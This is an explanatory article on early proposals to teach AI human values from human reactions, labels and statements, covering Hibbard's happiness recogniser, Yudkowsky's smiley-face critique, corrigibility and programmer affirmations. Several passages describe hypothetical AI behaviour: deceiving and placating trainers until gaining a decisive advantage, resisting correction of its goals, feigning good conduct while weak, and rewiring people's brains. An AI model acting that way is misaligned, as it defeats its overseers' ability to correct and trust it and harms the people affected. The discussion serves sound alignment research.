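# Early proposals to teach AI human values from human reactions, judgments and text

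## The problem of giving a machine human values

Value loading is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that would outperform people in practically every field. All software has a small version of the problem, since a program carries out its code even when the code does not match what the programmer intended. The problem is more serious for a machine that makes its own plans, because it may reach a badly specified goal in a way nobody thought to rule out.

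Between 2001 and 2018, a handful of researchers proposed that a machine could learn values from people's facial expressions, their words, the examples they label, the stories they tell or the ratings they give. For most of that period, nobody could build the machines in question, so the debate relied on thought experiments and analogies. Language models, which learn from human text and ratings, have since provided something closer to a test of these proposals.

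### Why the early writers gave up on rules

The obvious alternative to having a machine learn values is to give it a list of rules. The most famous list comes from a 1942 story by Isaac Asimov, in which robots have three laws: a robot must never injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction; it must obey human orders, except where that would break the first law; and it must protect itself, except where that would break either of the others.

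In *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), a short article for the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association, the machine-learning researcher Peter Turney argued that the problem was interpretation, because a machine must decide what counts as a human being before it can obey the first law. It might classify itself as human and refuse orders from anyone else, or conclude that most people are not human.

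Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also based his case against governing machines by laws mainly on ambiguity. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he wrote that laws need judgement to apply, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in the laws governing it. A year later, in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, he asked who would settle the hard cases. He argued that the laws would protect nobody if the machines judged their own conduct, and that if people judged it, the cases would be too complex for them to handle. He compared the approach with expert systems, programs that try to reproduce a specialist's skill from a fixed set of rules, which he regarded as a failed route to intelligence.

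Human societies get by with ambiguous laws because judges and citizens share a great deal of unwritten understanding. A machine would lack that understanding, so the human example mostly supports Hibbard's argument. He concluded that a machine would have to learn its judgement, with human happiness reinforcing the learning.

Besides writing ambiguous rules, people leave out rules they never think to write. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, illustrated this with a wish. A fire has trapped your mother in a building, and you ask a wish-granting device to get her farther from the building's centre. Throwing her out of the building would satisfy the request, but you also wanted her alive and unburned, along with many other things you did not think of. In a passage that Matthew Barnett quotes in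 *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Yudkowsky granted that all the judgements a person would make contain a finite amount of information, but denied that this makes the amount small.

In a version of its research agenda that Barnett also quotes, MIRI described a machine with the goal of curing cancer that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects. Its operators wanted a cure "without doing anything bad", but what counts as bad depends on cultural knowledge that nobody has written down. MIRI thought it implausible that anyone could write out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. It compared the problem to recognizing cats in photographs, where programming a rule is hopeless but people can build a system that learns from examples.

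Bostrom had stressed that a definition of any moral term must end in the primitives of a programming language, down to addresses in memory. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, reproduces a reply by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who pointed out that computer vision looks just as hopeless at that level, yet Bostrom took it for granted that researchers would solve it. Davis seems right at least that the complexity of human values is a strong argument against writing them out by hand but a poor guide to how hard they would be to learn.

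### Labels, rewards and utilities

Owners who want a household robot to tidy the living room might first give it rules, such as putting books on the shelf, toys in the box and cups in the kitchen. If the robot then took apart a half-finished jigsaw puzzle and shelved a cookbook left open at that night's recipe, they would have to add another rule for each mistake.

*Supervised learning* means training a system on examples that people have labelled, so that it can label new ones. The family photographs the room a few hundred times and marks each picture "tidy" or "untidy". A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the robot's program until its labels agree with the family's, and the robot can then label new views of the room. The result is a classifier, which can judge whether the room is tidy but does not by itself make the robot tidy it.

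*Reinforcement learning* trains a system to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The robot tries different actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more frequent. A parent could give the reward by pressing a button, or the classifier could score the view from the robot's camera every hour. Either is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what matters. Stuffing everything behind the sofa raises the classifier's score about as much as tidying does, and parking in front of a bare wall may raise it too.

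In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's first technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) expected this problem to get worse as agents become more capable. They argued that a very capable agent that maximises reward is likely to find clever ways to seize control of its own inputs, and to neglect the features of the world that the reward was supposed to track. If trainers punished these attempts, the agent would have an incentive to deceive and placate them until it had gained a decisive advantage.

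A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome or history a number, which an agent tries to make as high as it can. Reward is a signal that reaches the agent, whereas utility attaches to what happens in the world, whether or not the camera catches it. An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will bring about, so the standard formula weights each outcome by its probability:

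EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

EU(a) is the expected utility of action *a*, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes that action, and U(o) is the utility assigned to that outcome. The sum runs over all the outcomes.

Suppose the family values a tidy room at 10, a tidy room with a broken vase at 2, and an untidy room at 0. If the robot works fast, it will certainly finish but has a 30 per cent chance of breaking the vase, so the expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If it works slowly, it breaks nothing but has a 10 per cent chance of running out of battery before the room is tidy, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and the robot chooses the slow plan. If the programmer forgot about the vase and scored any tidy room at 10, the fast plan would have an expected utility of 10 and the slow plan would still have 9. The robot would then work fast, even though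 it had calculated correctly from the values it was given.

Nate Soares of MIRI gave the same diagnosis in a 2017 talk that Barnett quotes. He was discussing a scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

### Concept, pursuit and correction

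The family could ask three questions about its robot, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others.

The robot may sort every photograph correctly and still have the wrong concept of "tidy". If all the tidy pictures happened to show the room in daylight, for instance, it might treat daylight as part of being tidy, and nobody would notice the mistake until the robot judged the room in the evening.

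A robot could label any room as tidy or untidy just as the family would, yet pursue something other than tidiness, such as getting the parent to press the button. Its knowledge of tidiness would then be useful mainly for predicting when the parent will press it.

A machine with the wrong values may resist correction. Suppose the owners of the robot whose utility function leaves out the vase notice the omission and want to add the missing number. The robot's present function scores working fast at 10 and working slowly at 9. The repair would make the robot work slowly, so the present function rates it as a loss. An agent that could foresee this, and that strictly maximised its function, would have a reason to prevent the repair, even without fear of change or ill will. Researchers call the absence of such resistance *corrigibility*. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014)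 listed six supporting documents, starting with a paper on corrigibility and including a separate one on the value learning problem.

Soares and Fallenstein divided the subject in much the same way. They asked how to specify beneficial goals formally, how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, and how to make sure it cooperates while its programmers improve it, since the first version is bound to contain mistakes. Their first question matches the one about concepts only loosely, because a machine might have an excellent idea of what people value and still give its makers no formula they could use as a goal. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan from the end of the period, combines concept and pursuit in one requirement, that an agent understand its user's intentions and robustly achieve them.

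### Why language seemed likely to come too late

People normally explain what they want to a helper rather than handing over a stack of photographs or a formula. Whether explaining could work for an advanced AI depends partly on when machines come to understand ordinary language, and several of these writers were pessimistic about that.

*Superintelligence 20* summarises a timing problem that Bostrom described. An unintelligent system may be unable even to represent anything that people value, but a superintelligent one may be able to resist attempts to change its goals. The solution is to give the machine values in the period between, when it understands people well and they can still alter it. Davis thought human ethics was one of the easier things for an AI to learn, but even he did not count on such understanding arriving early. He suggested instructing the machine to do nothing that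 a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of, and conceded that this was impossible until an AI had "a very powerful understanding".

Yudkowsky and his colleagues seem to have expected very little time to pass between machines that could understand English and machines that could control the planet. One piece of evidence is an online exchange from 2010. A sceptic could imagine a machine that would someday understand an English sentence, but not one that ran the planet. Another commenter answered that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Yudkowsky quoted that line in a comment, which Barnett cites in his notes, and added: "Well said. I shall have to try to remember that tagline." Somebody else objected that people might once have said the same about playing good chess, and received the reply that understanding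 requires a much deeper model than playing does.

Barnett guesses from the exchange that people at MIRI expected language understanding to arrive just before human-level AI, too late to help specify a machine's goals. An approving reply in a comment thread is weak evidence for this on its own. Stronger evidence comes from Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, whom Barnett quotes. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not foreseen "GPT-3 or GPT-4 levels of NLP ability so early". (GPT-3 and GPT-4 are language models that OpenAI released in 2020 and 2023; NLP is natural language processing.) By "early" he meant, for example, before AI could match people at science in general. He said this updated some of their models of AI, but denied that their case for danger had ever depended on machines being bad at language. Yudkowsky was himself surprised at how long GPT-4-like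 systems stayed near the human range. He explained that he found it easier to picture the endpoint, where a machine has every ability, than a stage where it has some abilities and lacks others.

Forecasters outside MIRI also underestimated language models. *Language models surprised us* reports that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, expected the best model of June 2022 to score about 13 per cent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best model scored 50 per cent. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. These forecasts make MIRI's surprise at the pace look ordinary. They are less relevant to the order in which abilities would arrive, which is what mattered for value loading, because a machine that understands instructions years before it can outwit its makers gives them time to use that understanding.

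Hibbard had been more hopeful about the order. He thought that relatively simple machines could learn to recognise human happiness first, and that their makers could then build the result into more powerful ones. His was the earliest of the main proposals for drawing a machine's values from people:

- **2001:** Hibbard proposes machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that find human happiness rewarding. Yudkowsky attacks the idea in *Magical Categories* (2008).
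- **2011:** Daniel Dewey describes an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function and treats what it observes as evidence about it.
- **2012:** Hibbard returns with a plan for learning values from conversation.
- **2014:** Paul Christiano proposes agents that choose whatever action their overseer would rate most highly.
- **From 2014:** Soares and MIRI work on learning from labelled outcomes, with questions to people about cases the labels leave undecided.
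- **2016:** Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison propose teaching good conduct through stories.
- **2017:** Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind train agents on human comparisons between pairs of behaviours.
- **2018:** *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* turns learning a reward from people into a general research programme.

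## Hibbard's happiness recogniser and the smiley-face objection

Hibbard's proposal started from how animals learn. Food pleases an animal and injury hurts it, so it learns to repeat what led to food and avoid what led to injury. A learning machine needs some equivalent of these basic values, and Hibbard wanted its builders to choose love for every human being, by which he meant wanting people to be happy and prosper.

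### The design of 2001

Hibbard wanted to start by training simple machines to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Given a recording of two friends laughing over dinner, such a machine would judge that both were happy. The builders would then use the finished recogniser to give a much more intelligent machine positive reward when people were happy and negative reward when they were unhappy. Hibbard called this hard-wiring. The intelligent machine would keep learning how to make people happy, but it would not revise its standard for what happiness looks like.

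A machine that responded only to people's current expressions would never take a child to the dentist. Hibbard therefore wanted it also to learn to predict future happiness and to treat those predictions as values. He compared this to the learning programs investors use to predict securities prices, and suggested adding predictions of health and wealth.

Yudkowsky was already sceptical in December 2002, when he argued on a mailing list that a simple system driven by reward and punishment would disable its own reward machinery once it could modify itself. It would judge possible changes by its current goals, and the machinery could only make those goals less likely to be achieved. Hibbard (2002) answered that Yudkowsky was picturing too crude a learner. A capable learner has to work out which of its past actions led to a reward that arrives much later. This requires a model of the world, which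 also allows it to plan and reason about goals.

In the 2001 article, Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness. Suppose three people score 9, 7 and 2 on a happiness scale, for an average of 6. If the third person dies, the average among the survivors rises to 8, so a machine that maximises the average gains from the death. Hibbard's model was the love of a mother, who values each child and directs her love where it is most needed. He did not say how to turn that into a reward. In an email to Yudkowsky, Hibbard (2006) suggested counting the dead as maximally unhappy and giving unhappiness more weight than happiness. If the bottom of the scale is 0, the death in the example then lowers the average from 6 to about 5.3.

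Hibbard also thought it very dangerous to give a machine any self-interested values. Even a wish to be with people, which is a normal part of love, might lead a machine to force its company on them, so he preferred to reward the machine when people wanted to be with it. He expected the public to support a legal requirement that intelligent machines love all humans, for the same reason that people support safety rules for cars. His main concern was political and his technical design was only a sketch, which partly explains why his critics found so much missing from it.

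### From fixed recognition to human agreement

Hard-wiring the recogniser makes its mistakes permanent. In a 2004 conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning. He expected the world to change, especially under the influence of intelligent machines, and thought a recogniser that changed with it would be safer.

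The new design had two layers of learning processes. The first, the recognisers, would learn to identify human beings and their happiness, and agreement from people would reinforce them. The second would learn how to act, and its reward would be human happiness as the recognisers defined it at the time. If the recognisers classified a man's nervous laughter at a funeral as joy, people could disagree. The recognisers would then adjust, and making people laugh nervously would no longer be rewarded. Hibbard compared this to human beings, who also find other people's expressions rewarding and keep learning how to read them.

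The machine counts agreement only from those it currently recognises as people. This is a weak point in the design, because a machine that mistook talking dolls for humans could then seek the dolls' agreement.

In 2006 Hibbard rejected his earlier idea of hard-wired recognition, though he was not sure it had to end badly. He thought a very intelligent machine might realise that people would be happier in some other physical form, and then modify itself to keep recognising them as human. But he reasoned that if he was relying on the machine to do that, he might as well design it to learn continually from the start. By 2008 he had also replaced happiness with "long-term life satisfaction". He proposed a social contract requiring any mind much more intelligent than a normal human to value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds.

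### The tank story and the tiny smiling faces

Yudkowsky (2008) made his best-known criticism of Hibbard in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* that he had circulated in draft in 2006. He quoted the 2001 proposal and asked whether a network trained to recognise smiles would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face with smiling human faces. If a superintelligence took its values from such a network, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" The faces are tiny because a machine that maximises the number of smiles can make more of them if each uses less matter.

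Yudkowsky told a story about tanks to show that networks do make this kind of mistake. In the version in *Magical Categories*, the US Army wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers collected 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified the other half perfectly, so it had not merely memorised its examples. But in the Pentagon's own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

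The story is probably not true. Yudkowsky warned in a note to the chapter that it might be apocryphal, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the website gwern.net, traces dozens of versions that contradict one another about nearly everything. In the version that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published in 1992, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email that appears under *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Fredkin recalls a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier. The speaker described a network that could detect tanks, and Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

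Fredkin does not say that anyone confirmed his suspicion. The gwern.net essay suggests that the talk concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Related research from their group used a processing step that removed overall brightness, so their system may have been unable to make the mistake. Kanal remembered the project as a success that the Army later classified.

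Still, the kind of failure in the story is real. In a first-hand anecdote, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described a friend in Italy who had trained a machine to distinguish Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that one corner of the page was enough to separate them, because one group tended to end on a whole note and the other on quarter notes. His friend checked and found that the machine had learned this difference.

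Yudkowsky's criticism combines three claims, and he and Hibbard were not always arguing about the same one. The first is that a machine may misjudge what counts as a smile. The second is that even a machine that identifies smiles perfectly will still pursue smiles, which are only a proxy for happiness. The third is that the machine will behave well while it is weak, so nobody will see either fault in time to correct it.

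### Telling two things apart and giving them the right label

Hibbard (2006) responded indignantly to the smiley-face objection in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that Yudkowsky should not assume such a recogniser would fail at "discriminations that are trivial to current humans". In a public reply the same year, *Reply to AIRisk*, he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a smiley face from a person. He also complained that Yudkowsky had treated reinforcement learning as one primitive kind of neural network, when it is a general framework that many algorithms could implement.

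Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the mistake looks stupid only to someone who already knows what the programmers wanted. Even a galaxy-sized network trained on the same tank photographs would have learned the same thing. He wrote that "The AI *is* the code", so there is no separate machine to check the code and send it back if it does something unintended.

A week later, in a longer email, Yudkowsky (2006) distinguished telling things apart from classifying them. Two photographs, one with a tank and one without, are different strings of ones and zeros, and a program can tell them apart by checking whether the strings match. Nothing in either string marks it as a positive example. If the researchers had wanted a weather detector and the network had learned to find tanks, they would have thought the network equally stupid, even though the photographs and labels were exactly the same.

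He illustrated the point with a small set of labelled images, which he revised for *Magical Categories*. The machine learns from the training images and meets the others after it has become a superintelligence:

| Images | The labels people want | Other labels that fit the training |
|---|---|---|
| Training: three human smiles | smile | smile |
| Training: four frowns, two cats, a boat, a car | not a smile | not a smile |
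| Later: one human smile | smile | smile |
| Later: two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories | not a smile | not a smile |
| Later: two molecular smiley faces | not a smile | **smile** |

Both sets of labels fit all the machine's training data. Yudkowsky granted that a superintelligence would notice that molecular smiley faces differ from human smiles. But human smiles also differ from one another, and the machine still has to determine which differences matter.

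The machine's ability to tell human smiles from molecular ones could make matters worse. As one commenter on *Magical Categories* observed, a machine could not set out to make molecular smiles in particular unless it could distinguish them. If it can, and counts both kinds as smiles, it can work out which takes fewer resources to produce. Yudkowsky's scenario is therefore not contradictory, although the AI researcher Richard Loosemore later argued on Hibbard's behalf that it was.

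Hibbard gave a better reply in the last message of the exchange. People disagree about odd cases, but they agree about many ordinary ones, which is how they understand each other. Hibbard (2006) argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine, if rewarded for agreeing with people about categories, will learn the categories that people share, and almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a human being.

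This addresses the worry about the boundary by identifying a source for the missing information, but whether that is enough depends on the hard cases. Yudkowsky's best example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long public dispute. A machine trained on any number of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would learn nothing about whether withdrawing her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not affect how anyone labelled the pictures. A powerful machine would create many more situations that nobody had thought about, and there would be no consensus on those for it to learn.

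### What the number of possible concepts proves

*Magical Categories* also contains a mathematical argument. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each with two possible values. There are therefore 2^65536 possible images, a number with almost 20,000 digits. A concept here gives a yes or no answer for every possible image, so there are 2^(2^65536) concepts.

The argument is easier to follow with four-pixel images, since there are only 2^4 = 16 of them and 2^16 = 65,536 concepts. Each time a person labels a new image, half of the remaining concepts are ruled out because they misclassify it. After ten labels, 2^6 = 64 concepts are left. Each of the six unlabelled images is included by 32 of these concepts and excluded by the other 32, so a learner that treated all concepts alike would have learned nothing about those six images. It would need labels for all 16 images,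 and for all 2^65536 of the larger pictures.

Every learner that can handle new cases must therefore favour some concepts over others before it sees any data. Researchers call this preference its *inductive bias*. Yudkowsky drew the same conclusion and said that the choice between the two sets of labels in the table depends on how the machine performs induction.

But the counting argument cannot show that the machine's bias will be bad. It applies to cats and tanks as much as to smiles, yet people have built machines that recognise cats. One commenter objected that the argument would rule out neural networks and all other induction, which often work. He proposed that a learner should prefer the simplest concept that fits the data.

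A standard result in learning theory shows how much difference such a preference makes. Suppose the correct concept has a description of *b* bits, and the learner always picks the shortest description that fits its examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases will be no more than ε if the number of examples *m* satisfies

m ≥ (b × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a concept that takes 10,000 bits to describe, an error rate of 1 per cent and 99 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 694,000 examples. That is a lot of photographs, but people can collect them. The formula does not include the total number of possible concepts.

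The result has two conditions, and Yudkowsky's worry still applies if either fails. First, the new cases must come from the same source as the training examples, and a galaxy full of nanotechnology is a very different source from a set of human portraits. Second, the examples must distinguish the correct concept from simpler rivals, which they don't do in the tank story. "Darker than average" has a much shorter description than "contains a tank", so a preference for simplicity would have led the learner to detect the weather instead of tanks.

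Later progress in computer chess has weakened Yudkowsky's own comparison. He gave training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves as an example of an absurd way to program a chess player. Sixteen years later, a commenter pointed out that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now uses a neural network trained on board positions. The number of possible ways to sort chess positions is also astronomical, but that did not prevent the training from working. However, the rules of chess settle who has won, which makes it easy to produce correct labels in any quantity, and nobody has an equivalent for human happiness.

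The huge numbers add very little to the case against Hibbard. The argument that training examples do not settle unfamiliar cases is much stronger, and it would be just as strong if there were only a few hundred possible concepts.

### Smiles without happiness

Yudkowsky thought the result would be a disaster even if Hibbard had solved all of this and the recogniser labelled every human facial expression just as Hibbard would. Once the machine had its own nanotechnology, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing".

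Here the machine correctly identifies smiles, but its makers wanted happiness and rewarded a sign of it. Hibbard's appeal to intelligence does not solve this problem, and Yudkowsky noted that it counts against him. A machine that clearly understood the difference between smiles and happiness would still pursue smiles, because it had learned to value them.

Another commenter pointed out that people behave this way too. Evolution gave us a taste for sweet fruit, and we drink diet soda. We like the company of friends, and we watch television programmes about other people's friends. Most people know that the soda is not fruit and enjoy it anyway, which shows that a creature can understand what a signal was for and still want the signal.

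Hibbard's 2001 design used voices, body language, and predictions of future happiness, health and wealth as well as smiles, and by 2004 he also proposed using people's agreement to correct the recogniser. All of this would be harder to fake than a smile. Yudkowsky replied that a machine could fake agreement too. It could mass-produce whatever it classified as a programmer saying "Yes, that's happiness!", and have these things say it about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

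Hibbard had asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of the idea, in which the machine would recognise emotions as well as any person does, keep relearning them as humans changed, and model what gives each individual lasting happiness and how people affect one another. These changes, together with his rules for the dead and the unhappy, deal with several ways a machine might harm people while raising its score. Yudkowsky compared them to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. That was too dismissive of the rule about the dead, which fixes a definite fault. But none of the changes gives the machine any goal beyond its own measure of happiness, however carefully its builders define it.

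### Good behaviour while the machine is weak

Engineers normally find faults by testing, and Hibbard's layered design seems suited to this. If the machine began to make smiley faces, people could frown, and the recogniser would learn from their reaction.

Yudkowsky answered that this correction would never happen. At first the machine cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody has reason to tell it that they do not count. It can get smiles only by pleasing the people around it, so it looks like a success. By the time it can cover a galaxy with tiny faces, its makers' frowns are a tiny loss compared with the enormous number of "smiles" it gains.

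This argument assumes only that the machine's abilities change, not that it deceives anyone. A commenter added the more worrying possibility that the machine might foresee what it will one day be able to make. The few smiles it gets from its programmers would then have almost no value to it, and its main reason to behave well would be to gain their trust. It might even tell them that it had understood the moral purpose behind their training.

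Of the three claims, this one depends most on how quickly AI develops. It is strong if a machine passes quickly from harmless to unstoppable. If machines gain their abilities gradually, some should be able to cheat in small ways long before they can cheat on a large scale, and people would have a chance to notice and respond. But a machine could become clever enough to hide its cheating before it became dangerous, and then the slow pace would help much less.

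### The exchange with Shane Legg

The most searching objections to *Magical Categories* came from a commenter who signed as Shane. This was Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later. Another reader calls him by his full name, and he describes the universal intelligence measure as his own. Legg developed that measure, a formal definition of intelligence, with the researcher Marcus Hutter.

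Legg thought rewarding happy faces was too shallow a goal, but he disagreed about what a superintelligence would understand. He held that intelligence requires good abstractions, meaning general concepts that pick out real patterns in the world. The tank network had started from nothing and seen only a small, biased set of pictures, whereas a superintelligence would draw on vast amounts of information from many sources. It would therefore form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness, including the parts that people cannot define. It might still fill the world with smiling faces if that was its goal, but it would not mistake them for happy people.

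Legg also suspected that once the machine had these concepts, it would not be very hard to make them its goals, because researchers could open up its "brain" and find them there. Hibbard wanted to train a recogniser first and build the powerful machine around it, whereas Legg would let the machine learn about the world and then make something it already understood its goal.

Yudkowsky replied that the world does not contain one correct set of abstractions for a machine to discover. An apple can be described as a red thing, a product of evolution or an item for sale, and the most useful description depends on one's purpose. Legg answered that morality is not an obscure way of describing the world. People argue about right and wrong in soap operas, in politics and on the phone after a break-up, and a machine that did not understand their morals could not explain much of what they do.

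By this stage they agreed on more than the tone of the thread suggests. Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence would model human moral reasoning very accurately, but he doubted that its model would contain the thing its makers wanted. To predict people, a machine needs to know what they believe to be right and what could persuade them. Bribes, flattery and drugs also make people say yes, so a category built for prediction would include them. He compared this to a man who believes there is a diamond in a safe he cannot open. Predicting the man requires knowing about his belief, but not whether the diamond exists.

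The comparison works for a machine that studies people only to manipulate them. It is less persuasive for one that learns from everything people write, because people discuss what they would think if they knew more and when someone's consent is not genuine. A machine that predicted those discussions well would need some grasp of the distinctions in them. Yudkowsky said in the thread that an AI could learn most of what it needed to model morality by looking at humans, and that the remaining step, from what people now think to what they would ideally want, was relatively short. Legg cautioned that a good model of human ethics would not by itself give a machine ethical goals. The open question between them was how hard it would be to connect such a model to a machine's goals, which neither could test in 2008.

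### What Hibbard conceded in 2012

Hibbard later found a fault in his proposal that he took more seriously than the smiley faces. In a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged that the AI would modify people to make it easier to give them long-term life satisfaction. He described this as a case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Hutter had identified in 2005 and Daniel Dewey in 2011.

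The problem arises even if the recogniser works perfectly. Suppose a woman needs good friends, interesting work and some hope for her children to be satisfied with her life. Providing all that for billions of people is difficult. A machine with enough control over the human brain could instead change her until she was deeply and permanently satisfied by looking at a wall. The recogniser would correctly classify her as satisfied, because she would be a person who really was satisfied, not a molecular smiley face or someone pretending.

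Hibbard's improvements of 2004 and 2006 do not prevent this. He had relied on people's agreement to keep the machine's recognition of happiness accurate, but the altered woman would agree that she was happy. Some readers of *Magical Categories* had raised similar cases. One thought the smiley faces were a poor example and suggested a machine that drugs the water supply to make everyone profoundly content.

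Hibbard still denied that his 2001 design would have tiled the galaxy with smiling faces. He said he had already explained why that claim was wrong, and that it was moot now that he had admitted the true error. Nate Soares's 2015 paper on value learning says he conceded the flaw of machines that mimic happiness. But Hibbard wrote about the machine altering real people, and did not concede that it would mistake an imitation for a person.

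Hibbard was right that the dispute no longer mattered for his own design, which he had by then replaced, but it still mattered for anyone who planned to train a machine on labelled examples. He had given up the idea that a machine would be safe if its reward was human satisfaction, though he had not accepted Yudkowsky's point that a very intelligent machine could learn the wrong category from good examples.

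## Human words as evidence about an unknown goal

Hibbard's first machine would have pursued whatever its recogniser classified as happiness, without allowing for errors in the recogniser. In the same year, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described a machine that would treat its own goals as possibly mistaken and use what people told it to improve those goals. Yudkowsky called the intended goal "Friendliness". He did not define it exactly, but it meant roughly behaviour that people would recognise as helping and not harming them. The machine would treat Friendliness as something it still had to learn about, mainly from its programmers.

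### What a programmer's statement proves

A young AI will often fail to see why something matters, so its programmers have to tell it. Yudkowsky called such a statement a *programmer affirmation*. The AI treats the statement as evidence rather than simply obeying it or storing it as a fact. It estimates how likely the programmers would be to say this if it were true and if it were false. It then revises its opinion using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

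Suppose the AI is 90 per cent sure that a plan is Friendly, and a programmer types that it is not. In one of Yudkowsky's illustrations, programmers object to 90 per cent of unFriendly plans and to one Friendly plan in 10,000. Among 100,000 plans like this one, programmers would object to 9,000 of the 10,000 unFriendly plans and nine of the 90,000 Friendly ones. The objection therefore raises the probability that the plan is unFriendly from 10 per cent to 9,000/9,009, or about 99.9 per cent.

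Yudkowsky admitted that he had made up the numbers, but they illustrate why an objection is such strong evidence, which is that the programmers almost never object by mistake. If they wrongly objected to one Friendly plan in ten, there would be 9,000 mistaken objections alongside the 9,000 justified ones, and an objection would raise the probability that a plan is unFriendly only to 50 per cent. In the original illustration, the programmers say nothing about 17,991 of the Friendly plans and 900 of the unFriendly ones, so their silence raises the AI's confidence in its plan from 90 to 95 per cent, but that inference is sound only if they have seen the plan.

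Programmers gain nothing by exaggerating their certainty to such an AI. If one in five of the statements they label 99 per cent certain turns out to be false, the AI will learn to read "99 per cent" as 80 per cent. A deliberate lie does more damage than an honest mistake, because someone who lied about one question may also have lied about the methods the AI would use to detect lies.

Yudkowsky acknowledged a circularity in this design, since a young AI trusts its programmers largely because they have told it that they are reliable. He thought this was harmless if they were in fact reliable, and pointed out that the AI could test whether they were. His answer works better for facts than for values. An AI can check one of his sample affirmations, that curiosity leads to discoveries, by being curious. It has no comparable way to check whether a plan that its programmers called Friendly was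 actually Friendly.

### Goals that can be mistaken

An AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to resist correction, like the household robot whose utility function leaves out the vase. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI instead treat its goals as hypotheses about Friendliness, so that removing a false one would help it achieve its aim.

He called this arrangement *external reference semantics*. The AI has to treat its current description of Friendliness as an approximation to something outside itself. An AI that tried to fulfil whatever its memory contained under the heading "Friendliness" could replace the entry with something easier. An AI devoted to the present description would leave the entry alone, but would also defend it against programmers who wanted to improve it. An AI with external reference has no reason to substitute an easier description or resist a better one, because changing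 the description does not change the goal, and a more accurate description helps the AI pursue it.

Yudkowsky illustrated the alternatives with comic dialogues in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of him. An AI with fixed goals ignores his protests. When he redesigns it to seek his satisfaction with its goals, it offers to rewire his brain so that he will be satisfied. After another redesign, it accepts his correction but has already transformed the Midwest while they were talking. Only the last version considers that it may have misunderstood. It weighs a ten-second delay against the harm of obliterating the Midwest by mistake, and asks him first.

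An AI that treats human words as evidence about an unknown goal asks people questions because it is uncertain, so it needs no separate rule telling it to consult them. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that has a 50 per cent chance of choosing correctly between two accounts of Friendliness on its own and a 90 per cent chance if it asks. Asking makes the AI more likely to act on the true account, whichever one that is.

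Treating the goal as something real also lets the AI go beyond its instructions. Yudkowsky imagined an AI traffic controller whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, to move thousands of vehicles at 40 miles an hour. It would then expect the same speed for the next vehicle. If a programmer, very unsure, suggested 39 instead, the AI would still rate 40 as more likely to be right. Yudkowsky considered this a small degree of independence from the programmers, which a more capable AI would need to correct their mistakes.

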